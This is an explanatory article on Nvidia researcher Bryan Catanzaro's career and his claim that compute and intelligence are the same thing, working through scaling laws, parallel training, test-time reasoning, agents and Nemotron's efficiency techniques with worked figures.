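# Bryan Catanzaro on computing power and the pace of AI progress

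## Who Bryan Catanzaro is and what accelerated computing means

Bryan Catanzaro is a computer scientist and vice president of applied deep learning research at Nvidia, the American chip company. He helps lead Nemotron, Nvidia's family of openly released models, datasets and training methods. He was among the first to run machine learning on graphics chips. He believes AI improves as people find new ways to apply computing power to it, a view he formed well before AI was much of a business.

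Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Training uses data to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an answer. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the more tokens it processes, the more compute it needs. Most of this work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built them for graphics, which requires similar calculations for many pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic.

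### From Berkeley to Nvidia

In 2006 Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley, working on machine learning with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. David Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, came to the university with a new GPU and CUDA, a way of programming it for work other than graphics. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro recalled that he rewrote one piece of his program in CUDA in about fifteen minutes, and that it ran about 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor, or CPU.

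The program trained support vector machines, which sort data points into two classes by finding a boundary between them. *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008) presented a full GPU version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The training algorithm changes the weights of two data points at a time, then updates an error figure for every point before it picks the next two. Those updates do not depend on one another, so the GPU version gave each data point its own thread. On the paper's largest dataset, with about 561,000 points, training time fell from over 18 hours to 34 minutes on a $300 gaming card.

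Catanzaro remembers a cool reception. At dinner in Helsinki he explained that he wanted to help people train bigger models on bigger datasets, and a couple of people asked why he had come to ICML at all. The field then prized new mathematics, as he tells it, and anyone who trained a model might do it on a laptop. (The conference did accept the paper, so the coolness had its limits.)

He had little more luck at Nvidia, where he was an intern in 2008 and later a researcher, until the company took an interest in deep learning and turned some of his code into a product. The product, cuDNN, is a library of fast routines for neural networks. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) explained in *cuDNN* that without such a library, every research group had to write and tune its own routines, then repeat the work for each new chip. Adding cuDNN to Caffe, a popular program for image networks, made a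 standard model 36% faster and saved memory.

Catanzaro coauthored that paper, but by then he had left for the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, where his colleagues included Andrew Ng and Dario Amodei. He worked on speech recognition there from 2014 to 2016. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, asked him to come back and build an applied research lab. Catanzaro hesitated, partly because about ten companies were already making rivals to the GPU and he wondered whether Nvidia could still grow. The lab later developed Megatron, software for training very large language models, and DLSS, which uses neural networks to fill in video game images so that the GPU doesn't have to compute every pixel the usual way. Catanzaro says that AI models now produce fifteen of every sixteen pixels a player sees, and that this improves power efficiency tenfold.

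### Two walls

Catanzaro traces his interest in specialized hardware to internships at Intel. In 2001 he was helping the company try to build processors that ran at ten gigahertz, or ten billion clock cycles a second, and saw the engineers "running into a wall". The Intel processor in his 2008 benchmark still ran at only 2.66 gigahertz, and the GPU that outperformed it ran at 1.35. He concluded that faster hardware would have to be more restricted in what it could do, and looked for an application that could use unlimited computing power. Machine learning seemed to be one, if anyone could get it to work.

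Chipmakers also face an economic limit, separate from the wall in clock speed. Moore's Law is the historical trend of transistor counts doubling about every two years. For decades the cost of each transistor fell too, so buyers who waited got more computing for the same price. Catanzaro now calls the law dead in economic terms. Engineers still fit more transistors onto a chip, but the transistors have stopped getting cheaper. His employer takes the same position. Huang pronounced Moore's Law dead in September 2022, as Every reported in *The End of Moore's Law?* (2023).

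Most of the evidence supports them. Cost per transistor is the cost of a piece of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it, so it falls only while transistor density grows faster than the price of the silicon. Density can easily grow too slowly. In an example from TechInsights' *Moore’s Law broken?*, inflation of 4% a year adds 8.2% to costs over two years, so if density rises by only 7% in that time, each transistor costs more. Milind Shah of Google found that the decline in cost per transistor stalled with the 28-nanometer generation, which entered mass production in 2012, and that costs then stayed roughly flat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

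More recent estimates suggest that transistors are getting more expensive. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, put the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip at about $5.40 with N5, a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and at about $11 with its much newer A16 process. The model behind these figures is proprietary, and Bajarin trusts the upward trend more than the exact figures. The model also covers only the cost of making transistors. A chip with more expensive transistors can still do a given job more cheaply if its designers use them better, and accelerated computing is an attempt to do that.

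### Choosing one workload

In Catanzaro's account, accelerated computing is distinctive because it deliberately leaves most workloads alone. "Every fast computer is also a slow computer," he told Interconnects. Nvidia picks a workload, designs hardware and software together to make it fast, and leaves the remaining workloads, which he put at about 99% of the total, to others.

GPU designers make this trade by giving arithmetic much of the chip area that a CPU uses for control logic and for caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. In 2008, according to Catanzaro and colleagues, the best GPUs offered up to ten times the peak arithmetic throughput of a CPU, but a program had to keep thousands of threads busy to approach that peak. A program whose steps must run one after another gains little from a GPU.

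The choice of algorithm has to change with the hardware. The 2008 paper used two rules for picking the next pair of weights. One usually needed fewer steps, but each step took about 1.9 times as long on the GPU. On the largest dataset, this rule cut training time from 4,571 seconds to 1,441. On a set of handwritten digits, it saved almost no steps and raised training time from 475 seconds to 864. The program therefore tried both rules as it ran and kept whichever was making faster progress.

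Catanzaro extends this sort of tuning to everything between the chip and the application. Nvidia's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* describes a talk at the AI Hardware Summit in which he included compilers, algorithms and networks of chips. On Nvidia's podcast in September 2025, he added training data and said that accelerated computing "has never just been about how many arithmetic operations per second" a machine can perform.

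But specialization is risky because designers may pick the wrong thing to speed up. Catanzaro said at the summit that researchers need "something general and flexible" to test new ideas, and a chip that fits today's AI too closely would get in their way. Nvidia's GPUs have included specialized circuits for sparse neural networks, in which many of the parameters are zero, since the Ampere generation, but he thinks people still do not use them enough.

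### Why one fast part is not enough

A program runs only as fast as its slow parts allow. The rule for this is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the original running time becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The code that ran about 200 times faster at Berkeley was only one piece of a program, and Catanzaro has not said how much of the running time it took up. If it were 95%, to pick a figure for illustration, a 100-minute job would drop to about five and a half minutes, making the whole program about 18 times faster. Even an infinitely fast GPU could make it only 20 times faster, because the other five minutes of work would remain.

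The speedups in the 2008 paper are well below 200. Training ran 9 to 35 times faster than it did with LIBSVM, a standard program, on an Intel CPU. Classification, which uses the trained machine to sort new points, ran 81 to 138 times faster. Catanzaro and his coauthors then improved the CPU classifier too, which not every paper of this kind does. They rewrote it with a better data layout, tuned mathematical routines and the use of both processor cores, and the GPU's lead shrank to between 5 and 24 times. For the handwritten digits, better CPU software accounted for a factor of 28 and the GPU for a further factor of 4.9. They reported no such comparison for training.

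Amdahl's law applies here too. The reported times exclude reading files, which was estimated to take about six seconds for the digits. LIBSVM took 270 seconds to classify them and the GPU took two. Adding six seconds to both reduces the speedup from 138-fold to about 35-fold. Against the improved CPU code, the advantage drops from 4.9 times to about two. The GPU is still a reasonable choice, but these figures explain why Catanzaro cares about the whole system. Once the arithmetic is fast, most of the remaining time goes to moving data around.

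### Megatron

Megatron had to deal with that problem across thousands of GPUs. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Catanzaro told Interconnects that some other companies then claimed nobody could build one with Nvidia's hardware. He started the project to prove them wrong, and chose the name because he wanted the "biggest and baddest transformer".

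The parameters of large models did not fit in the memory of one GPU, and training on one GPU would have taken far too long anyway. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that a single V100, an Nvidia GPU of the time, would need about 288 years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. The usual remedy was data parallelism, in which each GPU works on its own share of the data and then pools its updates with the rest. But every GPU must hold a full copy of the model, so this method alone does not work for models too large to fit on one GPU.

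In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) therefore split the individual layers. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix B. If each GPU takes some of A's columns, it gets finished entries of the intermediate result and can apply the function without exchanging data with the others. It then multiplies by the matching rows of B, and the GPUs need only add up their partial answers at the end. (Splitting A by rows would force the GPUs to exchange data before applying the function, because applying it to partial sums and then adding the results gives a different answer.) With this method, called tensor parallelism, they trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. They sustained 15.1 petaflops, or 15.1 million billion operations a second, which was 76% of what 512 GPUs would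 reach if each ran as fast as one alone.

The GPUs still have to exchange results in every layer, and only the links inside a server are fast enough for that. On servers with eight GPUs the approach worked up to about 20 billion parameters. To go further, Narayanan and colleagues, with Catanzaro again among the authors, added pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different servers. They cut each batch of training data into *m* microbatches that pass through the *p* stages as on an assembly line. Stages sit idle while the line fills and empties, and the idle time, as a share of the useful time, is

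(*p* − 1) / *m*

Their largest model had a trillion parameters and 64 pipeline stages, with each stage spread over eight GPUs. One copy of the model took up 512 GPUs, and six copies ran side by side on 3,072. Each copy handled 512 text sequences per batch. If every sequence were its own microbatch, the idle time would come to 63/512, or about 12%. They reduced this idle time by giving each GPU several smaller groups of layers from different places in the model. Using two groups per GPU halves the idle time but doubles the communication between GPUs.

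The system sustained 502 petaflops, 52% of the theoretical peak of its GPUs. Poor combinations of the same techniques could halve the speed. The authors also gave a formula for training time, 8*TP*/(*nX*), where *T* is the number of tokens, *P* the number of parameters, *n* the number of GPUs and *X* the speed of each. For a trillion-parameter model and 450 billion tokens, it gives 84 days. That was a projection from measured speed, as they did not train the model to the end.

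Later papers qualify this result. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports on a model about half that size, which ran at 113 to 126 teraflops per GPU, or 36 to 40% of peak. The speed per GPU fell as the number of GPUs rose. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a system that trained on 12,288 GPUs and reached a share of their peak speed 14 percentage points higher than Megatron did, but it still identifies communication as the major bottleneck.

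### Nemotron and Nvidia's interest

Nvidia sells the computing power that Catanzaro says AI needs. He is open about this, especially when he explains why a chip company gives its models away. He told Interconnects that Nemotron's first purpose is to help Nvidia decide what to build. The right design for a future GPU depends on details such as how much numerical precision a model needs, and customers who have paid a great deal to learn these details tend to keep them secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. The second purpose is to support everyone else who builds AI, because Nvidia has a chance to sell more whenever AI grows. He said it would feel good to call this charity, but "this is actually a business decision". On Nvidia's podcast four months earlier, he had given the same two purposes but put the community first.

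About 500 people were working more or less full time on Nemotron in January 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who interviewed Catanzaro, suggested that open models also keep research on Nvidia's chips and away from those of competitors such as AMD. Catanzaro answered that Nvidia was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community" but was not trying to prevent competition.

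## How more computing power is supposed to make AI more capable

At the HumanX conference in San Francisco on April 6, 2026, Catanzaro said that "compute and intelligence are the same thing". He supported this with four "scaling laws", which The Shortcut summarized in *Everyone's about to become a CEO*. Pretraining on more data with bigger systems makes a model smarter, and so does post-training on harder and more varied problems. Test-time compute, which is used while the model is answering, lets it solve harder questions. The fourth law concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction.

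To find a scaling law in the strict sense, researchers vary the amount of compute, record how well the models do, and fit a curve that predicts the next result. Pretraining has such a curve. The evidence for the other three is patchier, and for agents it is not yet clear what researchers would plot.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model works through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

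Training a system to predict the next token can produce something like intelligence because knowledge of a subject improves the predictions. A system that has learned some algebra will predict the next line of an algebra solution better than one that has learned only spelling, so training to lower the loss rewards learning algebra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data.

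Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls with compute along a power law:

*L* = *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. They put *a* at about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

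Small differences in loss matter more than they appear to, because loss is an average per token and the differences add up over a long text. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a sample of its own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The difference of 0.15 per token comes to 15 over a passage of 100 tokens, so the better model gives the correct passage a probability e^15 (roughly three million) times higher. Most tokens are also easy to predict (the end of a common word, a closing bracket), so a small improvement in the average can reflect a much larger one on the few difficult tokens.

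The formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted where they would fall on OpenAI's chart.

Training a model takes data as well as compute. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggested putting most of any extra compute into bigger models, so that ten times the compute would go towards a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With roughly the same training compute, it outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text.

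Their version of the law shows where returns run out:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and α and β are again fitted to the data. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If a developer runs out of new text, *D* stops growing and the last term stays where it is, however many GPUs the developer buys. (Better data can help, and companies spend compute on making and filtering it.)

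By late 2024 many people thought pretraining had run into limits of this kind. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines saying that scaling was dead, and the disappointment when OpenAI released its very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show that the disappointment was premature, though it is less clear that raw compute caused the improvement.

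### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, and the most interesting use of compute at this stage is now reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a math or programming problem. A program compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make solutions like those that passed more likely and solutions like those that failed less likely.

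More compute lets a model train on more problems and make more attempts at each. It helps most on problems that the model can solve some of the time, because in a common version of the method the model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, in which case the compute used on them is wasted. Problems that are too easy waste compute in the same way, so developers have to keep finding harder ones.

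Nvidia researchers, including Catanzaro, tried one way of organizing this training in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The usual approach mixes problems from every field. But a program can check a math answer almost at once, while testing a piece of software takes much longer, and the lengths of the answers vary widely. The researchers therefore trained on one field at a time, starting with human preferences about good answers, then following instructions, then mathematics, and finally competitive programming and software engineering.

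They found that later stages rarely damaged the skills learned in earlier ones, and sometimes improved them. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own output, which changes its behavior less than copying someone else's answers would.

They first trained their 14-billion-parameter model on answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 74.6% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, compared with 73.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528. It also reached silver-medal standard on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems. The extra training therefore did more than transfer the larger model's abilities. This supports Catanzaro's post-training law, but it is slightly at odds with the idea that compute and intelligence are the same, because the much smaller model was better at programming.

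Programming contests are close to ideal for this method because a machine can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, and more compute will not provide a way to mark the results.

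### Test-time compute

A model can use extra compute at test time to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make several separate attempts.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does only a fixed number of calculation steps, one per layer, to produce each token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to spread them over multiple tokens. It can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there, much as a person does long division on paper.

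Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models let the user turn such reasoning on and off with an instruction, which makes for a convenient comparison. Bercovich, Levy and colleagues (2025) describe the models in *Llama-Nemotron*. The largest, with 253 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 72.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.0% | 66.3% |
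| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.9% | 89.5% |

With reasoning turned on, the model's mathematics score more than quadrupled, but its instruction-following score barely changed because that task requires little reasoning. Some of the benefit comes from post-training as well as from longer reasoning, since Nvidia trained the two modes on different kinds of answer and used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning.

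Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had the same problem on a larger scale. Three of its four measures of capability started rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. But developers had started using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the timing alone cannot separate the effects of Catanzaro's second and third laws. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not speed up.

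Repeated attempts have simpler mathematics. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try has a 10% chance of success, ten tries give about a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, and twenty give about 88%. Each try adds less than the one before, from ten percentage points for the first to less than four for the tenth.

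Even this is optimistic, because attempts by one model are seldom independent. If a model scores 10% on a test because it always gets the same tenth of the questions right and never the others, ten tries at each question will still leave it at 10%. Someone or something also has to recognize the right answer. A computer can often do that for software or a formal proof. Otherwise, the developer can pick the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it succeeds. The developer can also have a second model judge the attempts, but that adds the second model's mistakes.

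Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of fruit, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude models were more likely to work the detail into their answers as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less affected by such details, but they tended to apply the solution to a famous puzzle when a simple question resembled it.

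In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With short reasoning, they tended to rely, sensibly, on hours of study. With longer reasoning, they gave more weight to weaker clues, although a few worked examples largely corrected this. The researchers designed these tasks to produce errors, and newer models may handle them better. Still, the results show that more reasoning doesn't always give better answers, because a model can use the extra steps to abandon a good first answer.

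### Agents

Agents need a lot of compute because they can work all night and one person can run several, whereas a chatbot works while someone waits for an answer. If someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the chatbot writes 20,000 tokens. Ten agents writing 50 tokens a second for eight hours would produce 14.4 million, over 700 times as many. They would also need compute to read files, test results and each other's messages.

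How capability grows with the number of agents is much less obvious. Several agents can divide up a job or check one another's work, and an agent that runs its own code can test whether it works. But Amdahl's law applies to teams of agents as well as chips. If half of a job has to happen in a fixed order, extra agents can at best halve the time. Errors also build up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly.

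The Shortcut's reporter described agents as a new category of demand for processing power. Catanzaro went further, saying that when everyone runs a company full of AIs, "that's a new dimension of intelligence."

Nvidia had blurred the distinction between compute used and performance gained before. Catanzaro's colleague Briski, in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, presented pretraining, post-training and test-time compute as laws about performance, but supported the last two partly with figures for how much compute they use. She estimated that all the specialized models derived from one foundation model could take around 30 times the compute of pretraining the original. That is a total across hundreds or thousands of models, not a measure of how much any of them improves. Her figure of more than 100 times the compute for a hard question is more relevant, but it also measures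 only compute used. Assessing the gain in performance would require knowing how often the extra compute led to the right answer.

A real law for agents would plot the quality of their work against the money spent on it. METR (2026) has proposed a similar measurement, the expenditure horizon. It compares how much progress agents and people make on a task as their budgets grow, and finds the budget at which they make equal progress. Measurements like this could eventually produce Catanzaro's fourth curve. For now, agents are a strong reason to expect that people will buy more compute, but it is only plausible that they will get better work for the money.

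### Are compute and intelligence the same thing?

The identity claim should hold best in pretraining, which has the firmest scaling law, but recent pretraining results are hard to explain by compute alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR later gave a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

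A standard scaling law predicts smaller and smaller reductions in loss at the current rate of compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With *a* at 0.05, that growth lowers the loss by about 8% a year, so the reduction shrinks each year as the loss falls. Lowering the loss from 0.90 to about 0.74 in one year, as OpenAI's new pace implies, would take around 45 times the compute. That figure is only a rough guide because the exponent comes from a different body of text, but it is far more than the fivefold annual growth.

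One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute all at once. A rough calculation gives this some support. Applying the same rough law for four years to GPT-3.5's 2022 loss of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.72. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.76. OpenAI may therefore have done no better over the whole period than compute growth would suggest, and the timing may account for most of the surprise.

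The published data cannot settle the question because OpenAI plotted loss against date, not training compute. Raschka notes that he would still like to see loss plotted against compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, though thezvi doubts that it was.

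Anthropic has given more direct evidence that methods matter. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote in December 2026 that gains in capability now came mostly from algorithmic progress, so a model's loss was a much better guide to its abilities than its total training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, also covers a statement by Sam McCandlish, the 2020 paper's second author and another Anthropic founder. McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less.

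Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't capture what that training adds, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, the big model that disappointed people, had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. These results are evidence against equating intelligence with pretraining compute. Catanzaro can fairly answer that he named four uses of compute, and that o1 and o3 got their advantage from two uses other than pretraining.

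Two broad capability indexes show no jump in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss, perhaps for a similar reason. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that this ability can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. If so, two models could use the same amount of compute on a question and benefit from it to quite different degrees.

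Catanzaro has a reply to all of this, which is that better methods are ways of using compute well. One can write it into the scaling law by giving each model an efficiency, *e*:

*L* = *A* · (*eC*)^(−*a*)

A method that doubles *e* then lowers the loss as much as doubling the hardware would. Catanzaro seems to hold a similar view. In the same HumanX talk, he accepted that the world can build only so many chips and data centers at once, and said that learning to do more with them would "continue to drive intelligence forward". If intelligence were simply the amount of calculation, greater efficiency could not increase it.

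If researchers work out a model's efficiency, *e*, from how capable it turns out to be, then "effective compute" will always match intelligence. The reply is therefore true only by definition unless there is evidence that good methods themselves depend on having a lot of compute.

Algorithmic progress depends partly on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. A company without the hardware for large runs would gain less from such an improvement and might not notice its value. Researchers also need compute to find better methods. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nvidia runs "a lot of expensive experiments" to decide how to blend its training data. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource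 in AI research, because the work requires it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

But Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. In that case, the size of the largest run would stop being a good measure of who is ahead, though the leaders would still want every GPU they could get.

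## Why he measures AI by intelligence per second

If efficient methods matter as much as the amount of hardware, speed is part of a model's quality. Catanzaro told Interconnects in January 2026 that people should think about AI in terms of "intelligence per second" as well as absolute intelligence. On a fixed budget, a developer can train a faster model on more data and put it through more rounds of post-training. A faster model can also think more in the time a user will wait. He expects fast models to win for these reasons, and thinks a good fit between model and hardware adds to the advantage.

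He has not given a formula, and a simple ratio would produce odd results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano a score of 15 on its Intelligence Index, and the model costs $0.02 per task. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model in July 2026, cost $2.75 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. Even with a score of 100, it would have scored only 36 points per dollar, against 750 for Nano, yet few people would conclude that Nano is the better model. His argument makes more sense as a claim about how much a model can do within a given time or budget.

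Whether the faster design does better then depends on how much quality it gives up at each step. Suppose a small model can make six independent attempts at a problem in the time a larger one makes one, and a program can recognize a correct answer. If the small model succeeds 30% of the time and the large one 60%, six tries give the small model an 88% chance, which beats the large model's 60%. On a much harder problem, where their chances might be 1% and 10%, six tries give the small model only about a 6% chance, which is below the large model's 10%.

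Training involves a similar trade-off. Under the rough scaling law from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.05, doubling the speed of training is worthwhile only if the faster design raises the loss by less than about 3.5%. The developer also needs enough good data to train on in the time saved.

### Better training data

Catanzaro counts better data as a source of speed. In the Nvidia podcast episode *What Open Source Teaches Us About Making AI Better* (September 2025), he said that improvements to the Nemotron pretraining dataset had made pretraining four times faster, which would mean that a model needs only a quarter of the compute to learn as much. He did not say which versions of the data he had compared or how he had judged the resulting models equally good.

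Filtering removes duplicates and text that teaches a model little. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the technical report on a small reasoning model, describes how Nvidia's researchers graded web pages by quality and gave the better ones more weight. They also recovered equations that earlier tools often lost or garbled. They opened math pages in a text browser that preserved the layout, then had a language model standardize the notation, which produced 133 billion tokens of mathematics.

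Rephrasing uses a language model to rewrite existing text, which can make a badly written page more useful or present the same facts in another form. Synthetic data is new material written by models. The Nano 2 team started with 88,600 science and math questions and had four models produce similar, harder and more varied ones.

The team tested one set of synthetic reasoning questions by training an existing model with eight billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens. The questions replaced web text that made up 5% of this data. The model scored 56 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with ten answer choices per question, while a model trained for the same time without the questions scored 44. On MMLU, the older test that MMLU-Pro is based on, the gain was only 0.3 points, and average scores for code barely changed. The questions clearly helped with something, but it is hard to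 call that intelligence when the gain on one test was about 40 times the gain on a closely related one.

Later work raises the same difficulty. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on Nvidia's largest model, describes generating questions modeled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In a trial, these questions raised a model's score by 11 points on GPQA, a science test, but by less than two on MMLU-Pro. The researchers excluded the actual test questions, but practice with an exam's format can still improve scores more than it improves general ability.

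None of these experiments confirms the fourfold figure. To confirm it, Nvidia would have to train models on the old and new data until they performed equally well on a broad set of tests, then compare the compute used. A full account would include the compute used to make the data, although Nvidia can spread that compute over many models.

### Cheaper layers

A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating everything, the model keeps information about those tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. Long chains of reasoning therefore become slow and use a lot of GPU memory.

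Nemotron's hybrid models replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token. The dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on Nvidia's middle-sized model, give a rough estimate of the savings. An attention layer in that model stores 512 numbers per token, while a Mamba layer stores about a million however long the text is. Below about 2,000 tokens, the Mamba layer needs more space. At 72,000 tokens, the length in Nvidia's speed test for this model, the attention layer stores 35 times as much, and at a million tokens about 500 times as much.

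A fixed-size summary has to leave things out, so the models keep a few attention layers to find exact details from earlier in the text. Nvidia made Nano 2 from a 12-billion-parameter model with 62 layers: six attention layers, 28 Mamba layers and 28 ordinary layers that process each token separately.

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic. Part of the model is split into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion for any one token. The GPUs must still store every expert, and in large systems they have to send tokens to one another to reach the right ones. In Super, Nvidia compresses each token's representation fourfold before sending it to the experts. This lets the model have four times as many experts and use four times as many for each token.

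Multi-token prediction reduces the delay of writing one token at a time. A small extra part of the model predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks them together and keeps those before the first mistake. Checking several tokens can take little longer than writing one, because much of the time goes to reading parameters from memory. With drafts of seven tokens, Super accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check. The average was 4.05 for multilingual text and 2.82 for role-play, which is presumably less predictable. The actual speedup is smaller because drafting and checking also take time, but quality should not suffer, since the full model checks every token.

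### Training with 16 values

Chips can also work faster if each number takes up fewer bits. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones, and the smaller numbers need about half the memory. But four bits have only 16 combinations. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Catanzaro's colleague Jonathan Cohen, who appeared with him on Nvidia's podcast, called it "pretty miraculous" that training works with so few values.

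Scaling factors make the format usable. NVFP4 groups numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scaling factor, which adds half a bit per number. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012 and the factor is 0.002. The GPU divides by the factor and stores 0.012 as 6. It stores 0.0053 as 3, which converts back to 0.006, and 0.0004 as zero. Any number smaller than about 1/24 of the largest in its block becomes zero. A second factor, shared by many blocks, keeps the block factors within range.

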